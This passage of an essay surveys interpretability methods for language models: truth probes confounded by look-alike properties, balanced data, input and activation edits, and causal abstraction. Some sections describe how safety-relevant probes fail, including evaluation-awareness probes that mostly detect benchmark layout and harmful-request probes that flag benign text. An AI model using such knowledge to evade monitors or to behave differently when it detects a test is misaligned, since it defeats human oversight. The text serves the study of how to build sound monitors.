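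Campbell and Fiske also pointed out that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the scores. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the correlations. To apply this to truth, we could use statements about geography to train one probe for truth and another for how widely a statement is believed, then train a second pair on statements about medicine. The two truth probes should agree with each other more than either agrees with the belief probe from its own subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies similar comparisons to 56 AI benchmarks. As Campbell and Fiske acknowledged, which property counts as the trait depends on the researcher's intent, so one researcher might want to measure a property that another treats as a look-alike.

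Method effects can be strong in probes for "evaluation awareness", which researchers train to detect whether a language model represents a prompt as a test or as an ordinary request. The test prompts usually come from benchmarks and have a rigid layout, such as multiple choice, while the ordinary requests come from chats. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on this contrast in Llama-3.1-8B and then had another model rewrite ordinary requests in benchmark format. The probe recognised 98.8% of the original benchmark prompts, but it also classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, and it classified none of a set of conversational test prompts as tests. Rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was evidently responding to layout. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False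 Sense of Security*, report a similar failure in probes for harmful requests, which often flag harmless text that is phrased like harmful requests.

Discriminant tests vary in strictness. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of a tool for diagnosing depression that may instead be detecting anxiety, which often accompanies it. Coston's statistical test checks whether an algorithm predicts the intended outcome better than an unwanted one, which someone has to specify beforehand. This catches an algorithm that mostly predicts the wrong outcome, but it can pass one that predicts a mixture of the two. If the four kinds of example in the table are equally common, s₂ ranks T correctly in every pair and N in 75% of pairs, so it predicts the target better. But among examples that all have the target, s₂ ranks N perfectly, while s₁ does no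 better than chance. Klein uses this stricter test, which holds the target fixed.

### How much equally accurate probes differ

Klein measured the effect in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four pairs of target and look-alike:

- In restaurant reviews, the target was the writer's opinion of the service and the look-alike was the opinion of the food.
- In short biographies, the target was whether the person was a surgeon or a nurse, and the look-alike was gender.
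- In Amazon product reviews, the target was a negative opinion and the look-alike was negation, meaning words like "not" and "never".
- In Amazon reviews again, the target was a negative opinion and the look-alike was the first person, meaning words like "I" and "my".

For each pair, Klein assembled training sets in which the look-alike matched the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of the examples. At 50%, the two are unrelated. Each setting had 70 ordinary probes, which differed in the layer they read and how Klein fitted them. Each setting also had 35 "erased" probes, for which Klein first found the directions along which the look-alike varied among examples with the same target value, and removed them from the activations.

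The study then edited the input texts to change only the look-alike. Crowd workers had written the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the others, for example by swapping the pronouns in a biography or turning "doesn't work" into "fails". Two judge models compared each pair of texts and were not told which text had been edited or what the edit was meant to change. Klein kept a pair only if both judges rated the target as unchanged and reported no loss of fluency or other major change in meaning. Both also had to rate the look-alike as changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where a word list determined this. The share of edits kept ranged from 41% for restaurant reviews to 93% for biographies. As a control, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms.

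Sensitivity to the look-alike is then

CF_N = (average change in score when an edit flips N) / (average score gap between T = 1 and T = 0)

The sign is positive if the score moves in the direction the training correlation predicts. Klein computes the gap on balanced data because a correlated sample would inflate it, as in the example, from 1 to 1.48. The value is 0 for s₁ and 0.6 for s₂. A value of 1 would mean that flipping the look-alike moves the score as much as flipping the target.

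The table gives results for training sets with a 90% match, with Qwen before the slash and Gemma after it. The second column covers ordinary probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best, according to a statistical test. The other columns show the average sensitivity of the probes that three rules would select.

| Target and look-alike | Range among equally accurate probes | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by conflict cases | Same, with erased probes allowed |
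|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.54–0.83 / 0.25–0.63 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.09–0.42 / 0.11–0.33 | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Negative opinion, negation | 0.03–0.12 / 0.02–0.11 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Negative opinion, first person | 0.11–0.22 / 0.06–0.25 | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |

In Qwen, rewriting only what a reviewer wrote about the food moved some "service" scores more than four fifths of the way from one class to the other. Of the 70 ordinary biography probes, 65 were as accurate as the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998, but changing the person's gender moved the scores of some of these 65 more than four times as far as those of others. Placebo edits typically moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

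Higher accuracy didn't reliably go with lower sensitivity either. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that a probe responds to its target doesn't help much, because all the most accurate restaurant probes responded to edits of the service opinion about as strongly as they should (0.84 to 1.19). But their response to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, only the discriminant evidence distinguished these probes, since the convergent evidence was good for all of them.

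The Amazon reviews show that the way researchers assemble a reference set can create a look-alike from a property with no natural connection to the target. In the original reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). When Klein sampled the reviews into training sets that tied each property to negative opinions at the same 90% rate, the score's median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

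Choosing a probe by its AUROC on conflict cases reduced sensitivity by 0.02 to 0.15 wherever the usual choice was noticeably sensitive, and lowered ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. When erased probes were available, this rule always chose one. Sensitivity then fell by 0.04 to 0.34, and ordinary AUROC by no more than 0.007 on average. The tradeoff seems worthwhile, since the method requires labels for the look-alike but no edited texts. But it doesn't fully fix the problem, because the best choice for Qwen's service score still moved by a third of the class gap when only the food opinion changed.

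In a further setting, which Klein reports only in an appendix, the target was whether an online comment was toxic, and the look-alike was whether it mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When the two matched in 90% of training examples, the most accurate probes tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. A moderator who trusted such a probe because its AUROC was above 0.9 would have removed the wrong comments.

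### Probes that never saw the target

Klein chose the look-alikes in advance. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used a probe's own mistakes instead. They studied ResNet50, a network that classifies images, and repeated this procedure for 148 kinds of object, such as horses:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on other images without horses until it has wrongly reported a horse in 50 of them.
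3. Train a second probe with those 50 false positives labelled "horse", against ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which do contain horses.

The second probe's training data contains no horse labeled "horse". Even so, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. By comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

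Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from look-alikes such as pasture, but their results alone don't establish this. If a first probe responded only to horses, plus random noise, its false positives would be the images in which noise had raised the score. These would differ from other images without horses along the first probe's direction, so a second probe trained on them would recover much of that direction and recognise real horses too. The procedure therefore produces some similarity between the probes even without look-alikes.

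Other evidence still makes look-alikes a likely explanation. When the researchers checked which parts of an image contributed to the score, they found that the car probe responded to road as well as to cars, and the building probe often responded to an upper corner of the picture, perhaps as a sign of open sky. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely above chance. Some of that drop may have occurred because the network itself handles objects on strange backgrounds poorly, since even probes trained on the outlines of the objects reached only 59%.

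A good test result reveals little about what was in the reference set. Someone who saw only the 74% test result would have called this a horse probe, but it was trained on images without horses, so on the sample theory of reference it can't refer to horses through its samples.

### Correlation in the sample, overlap in the model

Mixing has two sources, and they call for different remedies. The target and the look-alike may be correlated in the reference set, or the model itself may represent them along overlapping directions. Klein's artificial model of activations makes the difference easy to see:

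x = Tu + Nv + noise

Here u is the direction in which the target moves the activations and v is the direction in which the look-alike moves them, both of length 1. Their overlap is the cosine c = u · v. Suppose the look-alike matches the target in a share ρ of the examples. A probe that subtracts the average "no" activation from the average "yes" activation then has the direction

w = u + (2ρ − 1)v

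The second term appears because the look-alike is present in a share ρ of the "yes" examples and 1 − ρ of the "no" examples. Flipping N moves the score by w · v and flipping T moves it by w · u, so the sensitivity is

(w · v)/(w · u) = (c + 2ρ − 1) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)c)

If the directions don't overlap (c = 0), the sensitivity is 2ρ − 1, which is 0.8 for a 90% match, 0.4 for a 70% match and 0 for balanced data. If the data are balanced (ρ = 0.5), the sensitivity equals c, so an overlap of 0.7 gives a sensitivity of 0.7 even though the sample contains no correlation.

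Klein's simulations showed the same pattern. With no overlap, the sensitivity of ordinary probes rose from about 0 on balanced data to about 0.75 at a 90% match. On balanced data, increasing the overlap raised sensitivity by more than 0.8 but changed AUROC by at most 0.03, so accuracy is a poor guide to this source of mixing too.

In the restaurant reviews, the directions for service and food overlapped strongly, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. This may be why balanced training worked less well there. Balanced training brought the average sensitivity of the most accurate probes within 0.08 of zero for biographies and both kinds of Amazon review, but left it as high as 0.28 for Qwen's service probes. The overlap also predicted the sensitivity of the simple difference-of-averages probes fairly well, with an average error of 0.11.

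A probe can avoid the overlap by using only the part of u that is perpendicular to v, which is roughly the purpose of erasing. This weakens the signal. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the probe keeps a share √(1 − c²) of the signal, or about 71% when c is 0.7. Training only for accuracy does not favor this weaker signal when the look-alike does no harm in the training set.

Overlap, unlike sample correlation, also makes it unclear what the feature refers to. If a model represents opinions of service and food along nearly the same direction, the shared part may stand for a third property, such as how much the writer enjoyed the evening. We would then be wrong to call the feature a contaminated measure of service, because it might be a good measure of that third property, which nobody had labelled.

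*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds signs that models' representations of different numerical facts about people and places overlap. A probe could sometimes predict one attribute from activity that mainly encoded another. This tendency was stronger in larger Llama models, whereas larger Qwen models represented the attributes more separately. The overlap thus seems to depend on the model, and researchers can't assume that a larger model's directions will mix attributes less.

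Finding features without labels avoids the problem of correlated labels, but the features can still be mixtures. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) discusses a known result about methods that learn only from unlabelled data. Suppose a text depends on two independent quantities, a and b, each following a standard bell curve. Then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and also follow standard bell curves, so a model built on these mixtures can fit the data exactly as well as one built on a and b. Even when a target and its look-alike are independent in the world, such a method therefore has no basis for separating them. The proof depends on the bell curves, and it doesn't cover sparse autoencoders because they favour explanations in which few directions are active. The directions they favour may still not be the ones a person would name.

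Predicting activations from properties, instead of properties from activations, can help separate a property from its look-alike. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes an encoding probe, which does this with several properties at once. Suppose a model's activations appear to encode grammatical categories such as noun and verb. A word's identity largely determines its category, so a category probe might succeed just by recognising words. If removing the categories from the encoding probe barely increases its error while word identity is still included, the categories add little to the prediction beyond what word identity provides.

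Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, use a related method to divide the variation in a network's activations among a list of properties. In one test, they added a microscope-lens artefact to images of skin lesions and examined a classifier trained without it. As they raised the correlation between the artefact and melanoma in the test images from 0.30 to 0.94, an ordinary probe attributed more and more importance to the artefact, although the classifier did not change. Their own method attributed less than 1% to it in the last two layers. Methods of this kind need some examples in which the properties differ, so they cannot separate truth from wide belief in the list of cities, where the two always coincide.

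### Can balanced data cure it?

Researchers can remove the correlation by collecting as many examples where T and N differ as where they match. This works well when someone has named the look-alike. It led to the improvement in Klein's study. In Devbunova's study, a probe trained on both layouts in both contexts classified only 7.2% of the rewritten ordinary requests as tests, down from 94.5%, and recognised all the conversational test prompts.

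But balancing can introduce new look-alikes. Devbunova's conversational test prompts came from the MuTual dialogue collection, while all the ordinary requests, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chats. The improved probe may therefore have learned to recognise text from that chat collection instead of distinguishing tests from ordinary use. Devbunova acknowledges that some of the data are stand-ins. The same could happen with truth if the obscure truths came from reference works and the popular errors from a website about misconceptions.

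A low average sensitivity can also hide larger changes in individual texts. On balanced restaurant data, the median sensitivity of Qwen's service probes was 0.07, but the typical change in a single review was 0.25, up in some reviews and down in others. Placebo edits gave 0.06, though they were smaller than the human rewrites, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A monitor judges one text at a time, so these errors matter to its user even if they cancel out across many texts.

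The larger problem is that nobody can balance a property they haven't thought of. Even the known look-alikes soon become too many to balance together. Crossing the target with ten yes-or-no look-alikes gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 kinds of example, more than the 2,000 texts in each of Klein's training samples. Balancing each look-alike separately takes far fewer examples but leaves their combinations uncontrolled. Some kinds of example may also be impossible to collect, especially if the labelling process itself produces the look-alike. Data from several environments may break correlations that nobody has identified, provided those correlations differ between environments.

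A few checks can hint that something is missing. Rane and colleagues report how much of a layer's variation the listed properties leave unexplained. A large remainder may mean that the list lacks an important property, but it can also arise when a linear method misses how the network encodes a listed one. Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from an untrained language model. The network had learned nothing, so whatever the probe was using came from the words themselves. If a probe does almost as well on random weights as on the trained model, its accuracy is weak evidence of anything the model has learned.

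### When an edit changes too much

Input edits seem to avoid the problem of balance, because each text serves as its own control. Li and colleagues suggest using them to correct a score as well as to test it. The correction removes only the target from the text and subtracts the new score from the old one. For an example with both properties, s₂ gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, which cancels out the look-alike. If the edit accidentally removes the look-alike too, the result is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6, the same as the uncorrected score.

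Such accidents are common. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked language models to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, and found that the models also tended to fix typos and alter the length or tone. They correct for this by having the model rewrite the text again to reverse the intended change, then comparing the two rewrites. Suppose adding the look-alike raises a score by 0.6 and fixing the typos raises it by another 0.2. The first rewrite then scores 0.8 higher than the original. The second rewrite removes the look-alike but leaves the typos fixed, so the two rewrites differ by 0.6, the effect of the look-alike alone.

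The unwanted changes cancel only if they are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the intended change. Klein's negation edits suggest that the first condition can fail. Two language models that had taken no part in the editing or judging checked samples of the accepted edits. They flagged 12% to 22% of the negation edits for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for breaking the text. Among edits that added a negation, they flagged 24% to 28%. For example, "one-of-a-kind" had become "not ordinary", which is much fainter praise. Rewriting twice wouldn't remove an error that occurs mainly in one direction.

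Filtering catches many bad edits but not all. For the restaurant reviews, Klein compared the judges' decisions with human labels. Of the edits that both judges accepted, 94% were correct, against 83% before filtering, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. The accepted edits may therefore be unusually easy cases. Klein also planted errors in accepted edits. Both judges accepted at most 10% of the reversed opinions, up to 18% of the changes in an opinion's strength, and more than half of the small factual changes. But the ranking of probes by sensitivity was much the same whichever filter Klein applied, so bad edits probably don't explain the main result.

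Edits can also leave traces that hide an effect. When Devbunova's rewriting model turned ordinary requests into multiple-choice questions, it sometimes filled in an answer. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten requests as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. Leaving the answers in would have made the probe seem much less dependent on layout than it was. Researchers now check their edits extensively. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), one model judges each rewrite, a stronger model gets one chance to correct a failure, and five automatic checks cover features such as length and leftover gender markers. The researchers discard any rewrite that still fails.

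Checking the examples doesn't help when an editor can't change one property of a text without changing others. Klein's judges accepted only 13% of the edits that replaced Muslims or LGBTQ people with Christians or straight people in online comments, because the swap often changed what the comment claimed. For example, "The baker discriminated against the gay couple" becomes a different accusation if the couple is straight. Truth and wide belief are even harder to separate. An editor can change a pronoun within a sentence, but how widely a statement is believed is a fact about people, so the editor can only change it by writing a different statement.

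## What does the model's own use of a feature show about its referent?

Activation edits test the downstream side of a feature's causal role without requiring a new statement. If an edit changes the model's verdict on the Great Wall, the model itself uses the edited activity, not just the probe that researchers trained on it. How much this reveals about the referent depends on what else the edit changed.

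### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, provides experimental tests for three conditions that philosophers widely accept for representation. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the activity can misrepresent the property. Harding treats these conditions as building blocks for a theory and expects real cases to meet them to different degrees.

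An accurate probe is enough to show that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers remove the information and check whether the model gets worse at its task. Nobody knows how the model's later layers read the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. Researchers train several accurate probes that are no more complex than the later layers could plausibly be. Harding's "ablate condition" requires that the edit removing the information make all of these probes less certain. Suppose a truth probe gives "true" a probability of 0.99 before the edit and 0.6 afterwards. Its entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, rises from 0.08 to 0.97 bits.

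If the same activity also carries information about other properties, the edit could accidentally disturb that too. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". Researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, BERT loses its preference for "waves", and they conclude that it was using that information. But the edit may also have damaged BERT's representation of the sentence's structure, including which noun goes with the verb, which would have had the same effect. Harding's control condition therefore requires that probes for every other property give nearly the same predictions before and after the edit.

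In practice, researchers can check only the properties they have thought of, so the control condition depends on someone identifying the look-alike property. Harding suggests testing a long list of properties, since adding probes takes little effort, and comparing each edit with random edits of the same size.

Some popular edits fail this condition. One method trains a linear probe, removes its direction from the activations, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that this method removes more than ablation requires and can disturb any other probe whose direction overlaps with the removed directions. Suppose truth and wide belief move the activations along directions whose cosine similarity is 0.7. Removing the truth direction also removes 0.7² = 49% of the response of a probe that reads along the belief direction.

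### Correcting a mistake

An ablation can show that the model uses information about truth, but not that a particular wrong answer came from a mistake about truth. Harding tests for such a mistake with a "modify" edit, which moves the probes' predictions towards a chosen label without changing the predictions of probes for other properties. Harding calls the edit "correct" when the chosen label is the true one. If a correct edit to the activity improves the output, the activity had misrepresented the property.

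Harding's example is a version of BERT that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher pushes the probes' predictions for that word towards "noun". The explanation holds for the probed part of the model only if the model then gives "grammatical" a higher probability.

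We can do the same with the Great Wall myth. Suppose two models, A and B, both call it "TRUE", and each model's activity at the full stop contains two numbers: t, which truth probes read, and n, which probes for wide belief read. Both numbers are 1 in both models. Model A computes its verdict from t alone, and model B from n alone.

| Edit | t | n | Verdict of model A | Verdict of model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
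| None | 1 | 1 | TRUE | TRUE |
| Lower t only | 0 | 1 | FALSE | TRUE |
| Lower both | 0 | 0 | FALSE | FALSE |

Lowering t alone corrects model A and has no effect on model B, so we can use this edit to tell which model we have. Lowering both numbers corrects both models, but it fails the control condition because it also changes the belief probes' predictions. Its success is therefore no reason to prefer truth to wide belief. An edit along the direction of an ordinary truth probe is likely to resemble the last row, since training usually produces a direction that combines both numbers.

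The control condition also requires a reference set that includes some obscure truths and popular errors. On the list of cities, a truth probe and a belief probe would have identical labels and would therefore be the same probe, so no edit could change the predictions of one and preserve those of the other. If researchers have a suitable set and still can't change one property without the other, Harding thinks it may be indeterminate which of the two the activity represents.

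Harding's conditions are relative to a task, so a second task can help distinguish a truth feature from a feature for wide belief. Suppose we ask the model what most quiz contestants would answer about the Great Wall, so that "TRUE" becomes the right guess. Lowering a truth feature should leave that guess mostly unchanged, while lowering a feature for wide belief should make it worse. If an edit improves the model's verdicts but worsens its guesses about contestants, it has probably changed a feature for wide belief, whatever the researchers meant to change.

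### Swapping a stored value

More often, researchers copy activity from one run of the model into another, which they call an interchange intervention or activation patching. Suppose a network receives three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. We suspect that it first computes x + y, stores the result somewhere, and then adds z. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, 1, 2 and 3. If we are right, it stores 3 and outputs 6.
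2. Run it on a source input, 4, 5 and 6. It should store 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activity that we suspect of storing the partial sum with its value from the source run.
4. Compare the output with what the hypothesis predicts, 9 + 3 = 12.

If the activity stored only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, so an output of 12 rules that out. But storing y + z would give 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, the same output as storing x + y. A different source input, 4, 5 and 0, separates these two hypotheses, because x + y still predicts 12 while y + z predicts 1 + 5 + 0 = 6. As with a probe's reference set, the choice of examples determines which alternatives the experiment can rule out.

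If the hypothesis predicts the result of every such swap, it is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that correctly predicts both the network's ordinary outputs and the effects of interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that a system carries out a computation only if the computation is an abstraction of the system in roughly this sense. They also think a state can get its content from its role in the computation.

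In their example, a child or a network sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to decide whether the pairs have the same relation (both match or both differ). A natural algorithm compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. The variable that stores the result for the faces represents whether they have the same expression. It meets all three of Harding's conditions, because it correlates with whether the expressions match, the output depends on it, and setting it to "different" while both faces are smiling produces a wrong answer.

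This argument assumes that we already know what the inputs and outputs mean. That is reasonable for shapes and faces, but for a truth feature it partly shifts the question from the feature to the output. If the feature gets its content from the verdict "TRUE", we still need to know whether the model uses that word for what is true or for what people accept.

Real networks rarely keep a partial result in a neuron of its own. A method called distributed alignment search looks for a direction instead. If d is a direction of length 1, a swap along it changes the base activations to

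h_base + d (d · (h_source − h_base))

so the base run takes its value along d from the source run and keeps everything else. The search starts from a random d and adjusts it by small steps until the output after each swap matches what the hypothesis predicts. The network's own weights stay fixed. Researchers then report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test swaps with the predicted output. They usually estimate it from a random sample of inputs, because, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes, trying every combination is often impractical. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which no sets of neurons in a trained network matched the algorithm for comparing pairs, but a rotation of the neurons' activity did.

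Harding cautions that a swap copies the model's activity from another input, so it corrects a mistake only if the model represented that input properly. Swaps also carry over look-alikes. If we copy the state for "Baghdad is in China" into the run on the Great Wall sentence, t and n both fall to 0, as in the last row of the table, because the Baghdad sentence is both false and unpopular.

### Claims and evidence

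*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Its example is a chatbot refusing harmful requests.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | A layer's activity predicts whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from that layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
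| Interventional | Replacing that activity changes how often the model refuses | This edit changes refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it holds for new ways of tricking the model |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a given edit would have made it refuse | The edit would have caused refusal in that run | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

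Some counterfactuals are easier to check in networks than in medicine or history, because we can run the same prompt again with the edit. Counterfactuals about a concept are harder to check. To find out what the model would have answered if it had represented the myth as false, we need to know which edit amounts to representing it as false, and for that we again need the control condition.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the method behind each claim. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the evidence. In most of these the gap was a single step, for example when a paper reports a swap and then refers to "the circuit" for a task, as if there were only one. Another 12.4% of all claims went from associational evidence to counterfactual language, typically when a probe succeeded and the paper concluded that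 the model "encodes" the property.

The exact figure is uncertain. The raters were language models, and when seven of them rated the same claims, they agreed only moderately on the size of the gap (0.56, where 1 is perfect). Many researchers also use "encodes" to mean only "is decodable from", and treating the most conventional phrases as harmless lowers the share to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading the audit as evidence that the findings are wrong. But a label like "the truth feature" has the same ambiguity, and people who use a monitor may well take it in the stronger sense.

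### Why an accurate probe can make a useless edit

There is a real difference between decoding and use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, looked for a direction in Llama-2-7B that carries a person's year of birth. They tried an ordinary least-squares probe, a ridge probe (which penalizes large weights), and distributed alignment search. To test each direction, they swapped its value between two people, for example one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and measured how far the model's predicted decade then was from the second person's.

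| Method | Error in decoding the year | Error after the swap | Angle to the direction from distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Distributed alignment search | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

Making no edit also gives an error of 13.7, so the direction that best decoded the year had practically no effect on the model.

The reason lies in how least squares assigns weights. If we describe the activations by perpendicular directions that don't correlate with each other, a probe fitted to n examples gives each direction the weight

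weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the size of the penalty, and an ordinary probe has λ = 0. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the birth year. Its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. Another direction hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, perhaps by chance. Its weight is 0.001/0.0001 = 10, so it dominates the probe. A penalty with λ/n = 0.1 barely changes the first weight (0.24) but reduces the other to 0.01.

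Testing the probe on new examples doesn't always reveal the problem. It did in Llama, where the ordinary probe's error on new people rose above the ridge probe's. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the ordinary probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on new data, yet editing along its direction had almost no effect. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its effect in swaps, so the ridge probe's better result relied partly on causal evidence. Their recommendation covers probes for quantities, and they haven't tested it on the yes-or-no probes common in work on truth.

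A probe can also make a feature appear to cause something that merely varies with it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a model's state consists of two numbers that are always equal, and its output is the second number. Raising the first number by 1 doesn't change the output, even though a probe on that number predicts the output perfectly and implies that it would rise by 1. Ordinary data can't reveal this error, because the two numbers differ only when someone edits one of them.

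Guo and colleagues found large gaps of this kind in four pairs of language models and sparse autoencoders. When removing a single feature had an effect, the probes predicted its direction in only 17% to 35% of cases. Gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in its activity, predicted it correctly in 91% to 97%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probes, because it counted a prediction of no change as wrong and many features were active only at tokens the probe did not read. But anyone using such a probe to choose features to edit would have the same problems.

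A failed edit is not conclusive either. If a supposed truth direction has no effect on the model's verdict in one prompt, it may still have one in another. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) shows that the effect of one direction varies greatly with the context. Shafran and Geva gave a model the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" and estimated the effect of adding a direction for "green" at different words. The estimated effect was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word "green" as at the final word. For each of 50 concepts, they also computed the direction that would best promote it in a given context. In most of their four models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

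Shafran and Geva then trained "causal probes", restricted to directions to which the later layers are sensitive. These improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered concept-detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. That is a good trade-off for controlling a model, but the restriction doesn't ensure that a direction represents only the intended concept, because later layers may be just as sensitive to a look-alike.

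### When the edit itself produces the effect

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows why a larger effect is not better evidence that researchers have found the right direction. Swapping one learned direction often changes the output more than swapping the model's entire state at the same place, even though the entire state includes that direction. In one earlier study, a sentiment direction scored 109.8% on a scale where the entire state scores exactly 100%.

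Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole state. In a small Qwen model reading a film review, swapping one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state, so the remaining directions must push the answer back by about twice the whole effect. Swapping only the one direction leaves out this opposing push, which is part of what the network does when the review really changes.

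Most of the excess came from the usual training objective for distributed alignment search, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of swapping the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. With the usual objective, they also found learned directions that changed the output where swapping the whole state had no significant effect. A whole-state swap requires no training, so it is a useful check on any learned edit.

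A more worrying possibility is that an edit works through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. Suppose h₁ and h₃ both copy the input x, h₂ is always 0, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. On ordinary inputs, the output comes entirely from h₃, because h₁ has no effect on it and h₂ is dormant.

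A base input of 1 and a source input of 5 give the states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, moves h₂ from 0 to 2, and h₂ does affect the output. Someone who saw only the outputs could conclude that the network stores x along this direction and uses it there.

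Makelov and colleagues propose checks for this illusion. One is to split the direction into a part that doesn't affect later computation and a part that does, then swap only the second part. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against an illusion. Another is to compare how much the two parts vary across ordinary examples, since a dormant part will hardly vary.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the method may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Later results from Tanyel and Ayvaz give each side some support. The training objective explains much of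 the excess, consistent with the reply, but the excess is real and common. A successful swap along a learned direction therefore can't by itself show how the network normally works.

Suppose that swapping activations along a learned direction reliably changes a model's verdicts from "FALSE" to "TRUE". The direction may combine a component that correlates with truth but has no effect on the verdict with another that affects the verdict but seldom varies. The direction would then carry information about truth, and the swap would make it appear that the network uses that information, although it doesn't in ordinary operation.

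### Can any network match any algorithm?

Causal abstraction has a more general problem if the maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with such maps, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves the task. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, different inputs produce different activations, for each possible output every layer has some activation that leads to it, and the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit.

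The proof assumes that every input produces a distinct activation. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input, compute what the algorithm would have stored, and select an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. In effect, the map does the computation that researchers then attribute to the network.

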